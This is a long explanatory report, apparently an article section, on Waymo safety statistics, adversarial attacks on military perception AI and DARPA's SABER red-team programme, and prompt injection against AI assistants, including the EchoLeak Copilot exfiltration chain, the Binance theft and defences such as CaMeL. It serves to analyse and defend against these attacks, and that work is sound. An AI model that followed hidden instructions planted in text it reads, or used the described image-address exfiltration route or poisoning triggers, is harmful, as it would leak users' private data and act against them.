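The newest comparison with human drivers comes from Waymo itself and covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The company counted its crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA. For the human crash rate, it used police crash records and mileage data from the same counties, leaving out freeways. It then gave more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most, because busy districts have more crashes per mile.

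| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The advantage is smaller for some kinds of crash. Waymo's cars were in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93, but in 88 rear-end crashes that caused injuries, compared with an expected 169.

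The 95% figure is based on about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, which is very large even at the low end. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, for example, they would average 2.7 over the distance Waymo has driven. A fleet no safer than human drivers would then have a 7% chance of having no fatal crashes.

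The company has an interest in the result, but it publishes the underlying data and has described its method in peer-reviewed papers. Some of its choices could favour the taxis. It added an estimate of unreported crashes to the human figure for injuries, but not to the figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments. It also compares its cars with all drivers, including drunk drivers and people in old cars. That is the right comparison for deciding whether the taxis make today's streets safer, but it doesn't show that they drive better than a sober, attentive person in a new car.

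An independent study with less data had similar results. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicate reports and judged which crashes a person would normally have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers have and 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same injury figure as Waymo's. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Human drivers don't report about half of their crashes, so the 68% may well be too low.

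### Weighing the average against rare failures

On these figures, Waymo's cars prevented about 55 serious crashes. New kinds of failure would have to cause about that many over the same distance to cancel the benefit, and the known ones have caused far fewer. Waymo reports no collisions from the school-bus fault or from this autumn's closed-lane incidents. The company also cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that introducing slightly safer cars early could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

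This is a strong argument against banning the taxis, but it doesn't justify every use of them. The comparison excludes freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a useful result. California's order removed the cars from the roads where they kept entering construction zones and let them continue on the city streets where the evidence is good, so little of the proven benefit was lost. Limiting where a system may operate often avoids a choice between accepting a rare failure and losing the whole service.

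The absence of injuries so far is also weak evidence that these failures are harmless. Waymo's cars were in about 24 reported incidents involving construction zones or closed freeway lanes in April, May and the autumn. If one such incident in 50 killed a worker, the chance of no deaths in 24 incidents would still be 62%. Road workers have reason to want the fault fixed even if the taxis make them safer everywhere else.

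Waymo counts only crashes in which something touches its car, so the comparison leaves out other harm, such as a taxi holding up an ambulance for ten minutes. A city that wanted to include such harm would have to record blocked junctions and delayed emergency vehicles separately.

The average also combines many versions of the software, and a new version can introduce a fault that earlier ones didn't have, as the 2025 update did. A kind of disaster that has never happened in 271 million miles could still happen as often as once in about 90 million miles (the usual 95% upper limit on the rate is three divided by the distance). In autumn 2025 the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA, and would have needed 45 weeks to cover 90 million. Waymo reportedly plans to expand to 20,000 cars, which would cover that distance in roughly seven weeks if each drove as much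 as the cars did in autumn 2025.

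## Enemy attacks on battlefield AI and the SABER test programme

An army's AI systems have to handle difficulties that nobody planned, like the floods, school buses and lane closures behind Waymo's recalls. They also face opponents who study them and try to make them fail. These opponents usually target the perception model, which turns data from cameras and other sensors into a description of the surroundings, including where the vehicles are and which ground is safe to drive on.

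### Evasion, poisoning and extraction

The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025), a guide to assessing risks, divides enemy attacks on AI into evasion attacks, poisoning attacks and "oracle" attacks, which extract information about a model.

An evasion attack changes what the sensor picks up while the model is in use. A pattern on a lorry's roof might stop a drone's detector from registering the lorry, although a person looking at the same picture would see it at once. The attacker doesn't have to break into a computer, but does have to get the pattern in front of the sensor and know something about how the model, or a similar one, reacts to it. The operator would probably notice nothing, because the screen shows no box around a lorry that the model misses, so the mission would continue without a warning about the lorry. If the attacker instead makes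 something harmless look like a target, troops may waste ammunition and kill bystanders.

Poisoning corrupts the data the model learns from. Attackers must get their material into that data, for instance by breaking into a database or contributing to a public collection that the developers use. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) points out that an enemy can also use camouflage and deception so that the other side's own cameras record misleading scenes. This is a particular problem for models that developers retrain on pictures from a war, as they did with Maven in Ukraine.

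Crude poisoning lowers overall accuracy, which ordinary tests can reveal. A backdoor is much harder to find, because the model works normally until it encounters a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a certain mark. The National Academies call testing every possible trigger "intractable". A ten-by-ten grid of black or white squares, for example, has about 10³⁰ possible patterns. The system would seem reliable to operators until the enemy displayed the trigger, and would then fail during the mission. The National Academies therefore recommend software that monitors the model for sudden drops in performance. Testers can plant their own backdoor to check that the software reacts.

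Extraction means copying a model or finding out how it works and what data it learned from. The attacker needs to see how the model responds to many inputs or to capture a device that contains it, such as a drone downed behind enemy lines. Operators might notice an unusual number of queries, but they would not see the enemy examining a captured drone. Extraction does not harm the mission at first, but it lets the enemy rehearse evasion on a copy. The European Defence Agency warns that the enemy may then be able to degrade performance "at a chosen point in time".

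According to the National Academies, ordinary threats such as software flaws and disloyal insiders often outweigh the new ones that AI brings, and an enemy is most likely to reach a model by breaking into the computers around it.

### Why average accuracy is the wrong measure

Snow and dust also make detectors miss vehicles, but their timing doesn't depend on the enemy's plans. Suppose a detector is used in 20 equally common situations. It finds 93% of lorries in each of 19 situations and 33% in the other, perhaps on a road along the edge of a forest at dusk. Its average recall is 90%, so it finds about nine of every ten lorries if their drivers don't take the detector into account. An enemy who discovers the weak spot will send all ten lorries along the forest road at dusk, and the detector will find about three.

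average recall = sum over all situations of (how often the situation occurs × recall in it)

worst-case recall = lowest recall in any situation that the enemy can bring about

The enemy may lose several lorries before it finds the weak spot, but the same trick should then work on every drone that runs the same model, just as one software fault affected Waymo's whole fleet.

The argument for extra sensors is also weaker when an enemy is trying to fool them. Two sensors, like two reviewers of a target, are a strong check only if their mistakes are unrelated. An enemy can try to hide a vehicle from both at once, although this is usually harder than fooling one.

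Worst-case recall is difficult to measure. If a red team, meaning a group that plays the enemy in a test, reduces recall to 33%, the true worst case is 33% or lower. If the red team fails, a better one might still succeed. The measure also needs a limit on the enemy's resources, because an enemy that can destroy the camera can reduce any detector's recall to zero. It is more useful to estimate how badly an enemy could degrade the system with the time and money it is likely to have.

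### Printed patterns on vehicles

Several recent experiments tested how well evasion works in the physical world. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, designed patterns to hide a car from an overhead detector. They measured the detector's objectness score, or how strongly it responds to a possible object. In simulation, strips laid around the car worked best and cut the score by 85.5% on average. When they printed the patterns and used them outdoors, a poster-sized sheet on the roof worked best, cutting the score by 66% to 80%. They attribute this to the roof sheet being more consistently visible.

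Whether the detector misses the car depends on its threshold. If the car normally scores 0.95, the roof sheet lowers its score to between 0.19 and 0.33. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would miss the car, while one with a threshold of 0.15 would still detect it but raise more false alarms. The researchers knew everything about the detector, an older model called YOLOv3, so this is close to the best case for an attacker.

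*R-PGA* (2026) tested camouflage under different lighting. The researchers applied each design to a 1:24 scale model car and took about 1,200 photographs of it from all sides, at two heights and at distances of 20 to 50 cm. The table gives the same type of detector's average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. Lower scores mean a more successful attack.

| Model car | Strong light | Normal light | Low light |
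|---|---|---|---|
| No camouflage | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| New design (R-PGA) | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Earlier design (GCAC) | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| Earlier design (DTA) | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

The new design worked in all three lighting conditions, though less well in strong and low light. GCAC was nearly as good in normal light but lost most of its effect in low light, so testing in only one kind of light would have been misleading. The distances correspond to a full-size car seen from about 5 to 12 metres, which is much closer than a surveillance drone would normally fly. The scores are averages over all distances and angles, so they don't show where the camouflage failed.

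The viewing angle can affect detection as much as the light does. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) reports simulations in which a detector scored 98% on an ordinary car seen from ground level and 85% from 45 degrees above. With an earlier camouflage called ACTIVE, the scores were 65% and 0%. The researchers mention that tyres, which the camouflage doesn't cover, are a strong cue for detectors. A drone that missed a camouflaged car from above might therefore find it from the side.

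Distance limits an attack because each pixel covers more ground from farther away, and any detail smaller than that area blurs into an average colour. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) describes patterns designed for pictures in which each pixel covers 5.6 cm of ground. At that scale, a decal two metres wide is about 36 pixels across. From twice the height, it would be about 18.

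Shrestha and colleagues also compared their decals with controls of the same size, and found that most of the apparent success against detectors came from having any object on the roof. The design itself added at most 2.6 percentage points, though it had more effect on some models that label every pixel of an image. In simulation, the decal's success rate was 12.1%. The test with printed decals detected no effect but could rule out only success rates above 13.3%, so the printed decal may have worked as well as the simulated one or not at all.

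### Do laboratory attacks work in the field?

There are good reasons to doubt that attacks on battlefield AI are practical. The National Academies found that existing research considers attacks that need unimpeded access to the model, and judged these unlikely to be practical against the Air Force's normal protections. Shrestha and colleagues cite an earlier study that used printed patches and concluded that overhead detectors were much harder to fool than previous work had suggested.

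Some impressive results come from very artificial conditions. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports a 100% success rate in its physical test, but the test used few images, and the vehicle was an 18 cm model in front of a projected photograph in a nearly dark room.

A complete system can also be harder to fool than the model inside it. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on commercial systems that read road signs. Some attacks worked every time against certain functions, but overall success was much lower than expected. One likely reason is that many of these systems store a sign once they have recognised it, so an attack meant to hide the sign must work in every picture. If an attack works in 95% of pictures, and the system takes 30 independent pictures as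 the car approaches, the sign stays hidden in all of them only about 21% of the time (0.95³⁰).

There are also substantial replies to the sceptics. The National Academies themselves note that attacks often transfer, so a pattern designed on a model the attacker owns may also fool one the attacker has never seen. In 2019, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving, even though the attackers had no access to the system's inner workings.

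*FlyTrap* (2025) is probably the best recent evidence against the sceptics because it shows an effect on whole machines. The researchers printed a pattern on an umbrella that made drones following a person come too close. They tested it on three commercial drones without access to the drones' software, and their demonstrations ended with drones captured or crashed.

The sceptics seem right that a printed pattern is an unreliable way to hide a lorry from a high-flying drone. Their case is weaker for attacks at short range and for attacks on machines that act without a person checking. The successful demonstrations show that an attack is possible, but not how often it would work in rain, smoke or a firefight.

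An enemy would also compare such a pattern with an ordinary camouflage net, which hides a vehicle from both people and software. Anyone watching the video can still see a vehicle with the printed pattern, so the pattern is most useful against systems that nobody is watching, and armies are now developing many such systems.

### What SABER tests

In January 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced a programme called SABER to test such attacks under realistic conditions. Its manager, Army lieutenant colonel Nathaniel Bastian, told prospective bidders in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "are unknown" and that nobody had demonstrated adversarial AI attacks in operational settings.

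DARPA's 2025 call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, treats earlier research as an upper limit on what attacks might achieve, because most researchers had complete control of the model's input and full access to its inner workings. SABER is meant to find out how much of the effect remains when an attacker has neither. It covers models that interpret sensor data and leaves out language models, which are open to other attacks such as prompt injection.

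The programme tests a ground vehicle and a drone. The ground vehicle has to drive itself across rough terrain to a destination while the red team tries to reduce its average speed. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) indicates that the ground vehicle comes from RACER, an earlier DARPA programme. According to DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026), RACER's software can drive a vehicle off-road without GPS or a prepared route. Soldiers used it for long-range reconnaissance in a November 2025 exercise, so that a robot could go 12 or 15 km into enemy territory instead of human scouts.

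RACER's developers can now retrain its model for new terrain in a day instead of several weeks. That makes the vehicle more robust but leaves much less time to check new training data for poisoning.

The drone is a small helicopter-type aircraft, and the red team tries to make its reconnaissance or strike missions fail. Its developers are adding AI so that it can finish a mission without a human controller if the enemy jams its radio link. This protects it against jamming but gives the enemy a perception model to attack. The drone will probably have only cameras and heat sensors, while the ground vehicle is likely to have those plus GPS, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). The drone would therefore have fewer ways to detect that one sensor is wrong.

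The red team can combine four kinds of method:

- physical changes to the surroundings, such as printed patterns
- adversarial AI, meaning inputs designed to exploit a model's weaknesses
- cyberattacks on the computers that train or run the model
- electronic warfare, which disturbs sensors with radio waves or other directed energy

For example, a cyberattack might steal the model so that the team can design a better printed pattern. The attack has to work through the AI, so DARPA rules out taking over the vehicle's steering directly. One of DARPA's examples is poisoned training data that makes a model worse in one environment while it still performs well on test ranges. The usual tests before fielding would then give a false sense of security.

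Combining methods can make an attack more or less likely to succeed. If the red team has four independent methods that each work 20% of the time, at least one will work 59% of the time. But if a plan needs four steps in a row and each has an 80% chance of working, the whole plan works only 41% of the time. Laboratory studies usually test one step and assume the others would work.

DARPA's call for proposals says that the red team will get no passwords, planted backdoors or copies of the model in advance. The DARPA answers add that the experiments will compare several levels of knowledge, from complete access to almost none. This comparison would show how much protection an army gains by keeping its model secret, the main point in dispute between the sceptics and their critics.

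### How SABER measures an attack

The programme scores the red team with one formula:

effectiveness = 1 ÷ (*a* × *P* + *b* × *T* + *c* × *C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1 and reflect how important each factor is in the exercise. A high score means the red team did a lot of damage quickly and cheaply.

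Including time and cost makes sense, since a pattern that takes six months to design is of little use in a two-week battle. But it makes the score ambiguous. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for speed and 0.25 each for time and cost. In the baseline test the vehicle keeps 80% of its normal speed, and time and cost are both 0.6, so the score is 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43. DARPA wants a 40% improvement by the end of each exercise, which would be a score of 2. The red team could reach that by slowing the vehicle to 40% of its normal speed with time and cost unchanged, or by leaving the speed at 80% and reducing time and cost to 0.2 each. The score would be the same either way, though the difference would matter a great deal to a commander.

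Average speed also hides the worst case. A vehicle that always drives at half speed has the same average as one that drives at normal speed on half its runs and doesn't move on the rest. An enemy who can choose when to stop the vehicle would much prefer the second result, so the published findings should include the worst runs as well as the average.

### Schedule and results

SABER is a 24-month programme. The teams prepare for four months, spend nine months on the ground vehicle and nine on the drone, and use the last two months to write up what they learned. Each nine-month exercise has four experiments, each lasting about a week, in months one, three, six and nine. The first experiment uses only existing tools, to provide a baseline.

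DARPA planned to start SABER in November 2025 but seems to have started about three months late. HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026) lists a contract with Lockheed Martin worth up to $4.7 million that runs from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028. BAE Systems received $3.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). The software company Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

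If the programme started with Lockheed's contract, the ground-vehicle experiments fall in June, August and November 2026 and February 2027, and the drone exercise runs from March to November 2027. By early December 2026, three of the eight experiments should therefore be over, but DARPA does not seem to have published any results. The public may never see the details, because much of the work is classified as Secret and DARPA has to approve every publication. This secrecy is reasonable, since a list of attacks that work would be very useful to an enemy.

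The results matter most to the people who decide whether to field these systems. The Pentagon's test manual already requires testers to examine such attacks, and DARPA intends to pass SABER's methods to its operational test office and to US Cyber Command. The programme's scope does not include fixing the weaknesses, but the red team will tell the developers what it finds. According to DARPA's *SABER* page, the military could deploy the systems under test within one to three years, so some may be in use before the drone exercise ends.

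## AI assistants hijacked through the text they read

DARPA left language models out of SABER, although they may be easier to attack than a drone's camera. An attacker may only have to send the right email, without needing a printed pattern or access to the training data.

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in text an AI assistant will read, such as an email, a web page or a shared document. In the Korean column *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, the lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (2026) gives the example of an assistant summarising a business partner's document that contains a hidden instruction to send the customer list to an outside address. If the assistant treats that instruction as part of its job, it sends the list outside the company, although the employee only asked for a summary.

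### Why a model can't reliably tell instructions from data

A language model receives a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly calculates which token should come next. The software around the model builds this sequence by joining the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any documents the assistant has retrieved. It puts markers between the parts, and developers train the model to give priority to the developer's and the user's parts. But the markers are also tokens, and the model has only learned this priority from examples. The model can't summarise an email unless the email's text influences its output, and no fixed rule in the calculation limits that influence to the content of the summary.

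Databases once had a similar problem, called SQL injection. An attacker typed a database command into a website box meant for a name, and the database ran it. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending the command and the name separately, so that the database never treats the name as a command. The same fix isn't available for a language model, because it receives its instructions and the text it reads through the same channel.

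Training a model to ignore every instruction in a document wouldn't work either. If an employee asks an assistant to read Anna's email and do what she wants, the assistant has to follow instructions in the email. It must judge which of them the employee would approve of, and it will sometimes be wrong. An attacker can look for wording that causes such a mistake.

The damage then depends on what the assistant can reach, as these examples show.

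| What the assistant can do | What a hidden instruction could cause |
|---|---|
| Read one document and answer the user | A false or slanted summary |
| Search all the user's emails and files | Private information in an answer that only the user sees |
| Search them and load outside web addresses | Theft of that information |
| Send emails, make payments or run programs | Actions in the user's name |

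The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an assistant that has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out. An attacker needs all three to steal data through the assistant, so removing any one prevents the theft even if the model follows the attacker's hidden instructions. An assistant that can't send anything might still delete files, though.

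### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot had all three in early 2025. It answers employees' questions by searching their emails, files and Teams chats. Aim Labs, a security company's research team, found a way to steal data through it and published the details in June 2025 as *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*. Microsoft rated the flaw (CVE-2025-32711) critical.

The attack began with an ordinary-looking email to an employee. The email never mentioned Copilot or AI, and its instructions seemed to be addressed to the employee. Microsoft's prompt injection filter let it through.

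The attacker's email had no effect until the employee asked Copilot a question. Copilot then searched for relevant passages, and the email could be among the results. Aim Labs made this more likely by writing a long email with sections on many common office topics, such as leave and training new employees. The hidden instructions made Copilot pick out the most sensitive information it had retrieved and add it to the end of an image's web address. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent the information along with the request.

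Two other safeguards should have stopped this. Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers, but missed links written in a less common notation. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Teams service that fetched content from outside addresses on request. The attack exploited a gap in each safeguard. Attackers can buy the same product and take as long as they like to search for such gaps by experimenting on it.

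The flaw exposed whatever Copilot could retrieve for that employee, including emails, stored documents, chats and earlier parts of the conversation, but not the whole company's files at once. A successful attack on a finance director would therefore have been much more serious than one on a new trainee.

The employee had almost nothing to notice, because there was no suspicious link to click or attachment to open, and the browser loaded the image in the background. The training companies give staff to be careful about what they click on would not have helped. Researchers call such attacks "zero-click", although the employee did have to ask Copilot a question that brought up the email.

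Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers before the details came out, so customers had nothing to install. EchoLeak is good evidence that such an attack was possible, but nobody is known to have used it to steal data. Microsoft said that no customers were affected, and it was well placed to check because any stolen data would have passed through its own Teams service. No victim has come forward publicly, though a victim would have had little chance of discovering the theft independently. The fix closed this route but did not address the underlying weakness of language models.

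### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in a theft involving an AI tool. *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI and the Secret Service blamed a North Korean group, an accusation North Korea rejects. The next day, Binance's *Security Incident Update* said that an engineer's compromised laptop might have let the attacker submit withdrawals, and that the company had found no leak of the wallets' private keys. Binance published a longer report on 3 November.

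According to *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026), the attack began in June, when an engineer on the team that develops the exchange's wallets clicked on a malicious advertisement while trying to install an AI coding tool. The engineer got a doctored copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets.

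In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes several rounds of interviews with a company that did not exist. The engineer then downloaded a coding test that contained malware. Among other changes, the malware replaced a genuine development tool with a version that let the attackers run commands.

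The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) reports that on 20 October the attackers took over two wallet developers' systems from the hacked engineer's computer, with help from one of Binance's internal AI tools. Nine days later, they used one developer's computer and the other's stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs wallet transactions. They removed 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets in four minutes, then took bitcoin and other currencies.

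Binance received an alert and suspended withdrawals, but this did not stop all the transfers. It had to work out new procedures for revoking the attackers' authorisations, and the last theft came nearly four hours after the first. By 3 November, about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted. The company promised to cover customers' losses, but customers had been unable to deposit or withdraw money while it checked its systems.

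Constantin opens by saying that the attackers used the AI tool to take control of the wallets. The details in the article support a smaller role, in which the tool helped the attackers reach the developers' computers, and they used the stolen credentials and the script for the rest of the attack. The tool apparently didn't move any money.

The public evidence doesn't settle whether the theft involved prompt injection. Neither Constantin nor The Straits Times mentions prompt injection or explains what the attackers did with the tool. The attackers may have planted text that made it act against its users. But they already controlled an engineer's computer, so they could perhaps have opened the tool under the engineer's account and asked it for access to other systems. In that case, there would have been no hidden instructions for the model to detect, and the attacker would have been its user.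 The second explanation is simpler, but neither is confirmed, so the theft should not count as a known case of prompt injection.

Lee's point applies to both explanations. The company has to check whether it allows what an account is doing, as well as who has logged in, because an attacker can misuse an account and permissions that the company granted properly.

Ori Segal, who heads the security company Cybore, argues that AI played only a limited part in the attack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal lists the other elements, which were a poisoned installation program, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad, and says "None of it required a model." The new element was that the victim had an AI tool the attackers could use.

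This seems right about the elements Segal lists. Hackers have used fake job interviews for years, and have reused stolen passwords for even longer. The day before Binance published its longer report, Lee guessed that the attackers had probably used AI hacking tools, because the exchange was so hard to break into. The published steps neither support that guess nor rule it out. Landymore's headline also goes too far in blaming the theft on employees who were "vibe coding", or having AI write their programs. The engineer in June was only trying to install an AI coding tool, and Binance replaced the engineer's computer.

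It is less clear whether the attackers needed Binance's AI tool. The tool only saved them some time if they could have reached the two developers through an ordinary administrator's program, but it made the theft possible if nothing else on the engineer's computer connected to those developers. Binance would have to publish what the tool had permission to do to settle the question.

Segal advises engineers to run unfamiliar code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer they can delete afterwards. Segal also advises companies to promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports running a bad file during a job interview. Otherwise, employees have a reason to keep quiet, since reporting the file means admitting they were looking for another job.

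### How a small success rate grows

An attacker who can send one email can usually send a hundred. If each attempt has the same probability of success and the attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − success rate per attempt)^(number of attempts)

At 1% per attempt, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
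|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

An attacker can spread the attempts across many people. If each email has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends one to each of 1,000 employees can expect about ten successes and may need only one.

Some developers now publish how often attacks succeed over repeated attempts. Anthropic did so in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the model's safety tests. In the coding tests, no attack succeeded even with 200 attempts. The model was much more vulnerable when it operated a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. With extended reasoning on and no additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Additional safeguards reduced the second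 figure to 57.1%.

Robustness in one setting is therefore weak evidence of robustness in another. Anthropic has released several newer models since February, and their rates may well be lower. A buyer would need figures for the current model in the kind of work it will do.

The formula tends to overstate the risk for real models, because attempts are not independent. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If attempts were independent, the rates after ten and a hundred would have been about 38% and 99%. Some tasks are probably very hard to attack, so further attempts on them add little, while others can be attacked successfully within a few attempts. Even so, the success rate after a hundred attempts was more than 13 times the rate after one.

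*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports similar results from a large public competition involving 22 models. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 60,000, or about 3%, succeeded. For most kinds of forbidden behaviour, nearly every model failed within 10 to 100 attempts.

Competitors could see how a model responded and improve their next attempt. An attacker who emails a stranger's assistant often can't see whether the attack worked, which makes it harder to learn from failures. But the attacker can practice on a separate copy of the product and send only an attack that worked there.

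### Training and filters

Developers can train a model on many examples of prompt injection and reward it for keeping to the user's task. This doesn't make the model less convenient to use, and the low success rates for single attempts suggest that it helps a lot. But halving the success rate from 1% to 0.5% only lowers the risk that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds from 63% to 39%. To lower that risk to 1%, developers would have to cut the success rate per attempt from 1% to about 0.01%.

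A filter is a second program that inspects text before the assistant receives it, or inspects what the assistant is about to do. Like a sepsis alarm, it can raise mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose 10 of the 100,000 messages an organisation receives in a day contain an attack. A filter that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages would flag about 109 messages, of which 9 would be attacks. The false alarms do little harm if the software only hides the flagged messages from the assistant and still delivers them to people. The attack that the filter misses is a more serious problem, because an attacker can keep rewording a message until it gets through.

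*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, including training methods and filters, against attacks adapted to each one. In the original evaluations of most of these defences, attackers had success rates near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The researchers had more skill and computing power than a typical criminal, so ordinary attackers would probably do worse. But a test with a fixed list of old attacks would be a poor measure of the risk from more determined attackers, such as a group that spends five months preparing to rob an exchange.

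### CaMeL

CaMeL is designed to stop hidden instructions from changing what an AI assistant does, even if the model follows them. Researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich describe it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025).

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send the budget to the person named in the notes from Monday's meeting. One model writes a short program from this request alone, without ever reading the notes. The program opens the notes, finds the person's address, finds the budget and sends it. A second model reads the notes and extracts the address, but it can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of information came from and who may see it.

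An instruction in the notes to delete all the files has no effect, because the program contains no step for deleting files and the second model can't add one. An attacker could still trick the second model into returning the wrong address, so the software checks the address against the organisation's rules before sending anything. If the budget is for employees only and the address is outside the company, the software refuses to send the budget or asks the user.

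This protection reduces the number of tasks the assistant can complete. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, the assistant completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL, compared with 84% for a system without the defence, or about one in 12 fewer. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes it slower and more expensive.

Losing one task in 12 is probably a good trade for an assistant that can make payments, but it may not be for one that only suggests restaurants. The design works best when the plan can be fixed in advance. A request to follow the instructions in Anna's email is difficult, because the first model can't write the program without the email's contents.

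Someone also has to write the rules, and strict rules produce many requests for approval. An employee who gets 50 a day may start approving them without reading them, like the officer who kept pressing "Accept" on Maven's targets. CaMeL also does not prevent false summaries. If the attacker's text makes the second model falsely report that a supplier passed its safety inspection, no tool call breaks the rules, but the employee may make a bad decision based on the report.

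### Limiting what the assistant can do

Organisations can limit an assistant's permissions without a new design. Lee recommends separating permission to look something up from permission to change it, and permission to write a message from permission to send it. An assistant that summarises documents doesn't need access to the whole customer database or the ability to send data to any address. Lee argues that telling the model to ignore outside instructions is not enough, and that the system should restrict what the model can read and where it can send information.

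These limits hold however the attacker words the message. If an assistant can read only 200 project files, a thief can get at most those 200 files through it, however many times they try. In EchoLeak, blocking every outside address would have stopped the theft even after Copilot had followed the instructions. The same limits would also have helped if the attackers at Binance had used an engineer's account without any injection. Training the assistant against hidden instructions or filtering them out would have done little in that case.

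Restricting an assistant's access makes it less helpful. Employees want one that can find anything and act on it, and a company that connects an assistant to an administrator's account doesn't have to decide what access the assistant needs. Lee therefore also recommends keeping records of what the assistant read and did, and having a way to cut off its access at once. Binance struggled for four hours to revoke authorisations, which is a good reason to practise cutting off access in advance.

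### Can the flaw be removed?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that prompt injection may never be fully eliminated, because language models don't inherently distinguish data from instructions and so the fix programmers use for databases has no equivalent. It advises organisations to design their systems so that a model that mistakes data for instructions can do only limited harm. A language model may be the wrong tool for uses that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

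OpenAI largely agreed later that month, saying that prompt injection, like scams, was unlikely ever to be completely solved. But it expects to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive by using automated attackers to find weaknesses before criminals do. This could deter criminals who need attacks to be cheap, but it would do less to deter thieves with billions of dollars to gain.

CaMeL takes a different approach that can guarantee certain actions won't happen, even though the model can still be confused. This doesn't really contradict the centre's view, because the guarantee comes from ordinary software outside the model, applies only to what the rules cover and doesn't protect the text of the answers.

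People also have this flaw. Two Binance engineers, for example, fell for a malicious advertisement and a fake recruiter. Organisations still employ people, and manage the risk by limiting what one person can do alone, such as by requiring two people to approve a large payment. But a second copy of the same model would be a poor second approver, because a message that misled the first copy would probably mislead it too.

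## An Army network and Navy drone boats whose faults were found before fielding

Microsoft's customers were already using Copilot when researchers found a way to steal data through it, and Binance was already using its internal AI tool when thieves exploited it. Faults usually do less harm if somebody finds them while the system is still a prototype. In September 2025, a US Army security review found serious flaws in a new battlefield network, a year before the first corps began replacing its old network with it. The Navy learned about faults in its drone boats when some stopped dead during an exercise, one crashed into another, and one threw the captain of a support boat into the sea.

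### What the Army network does

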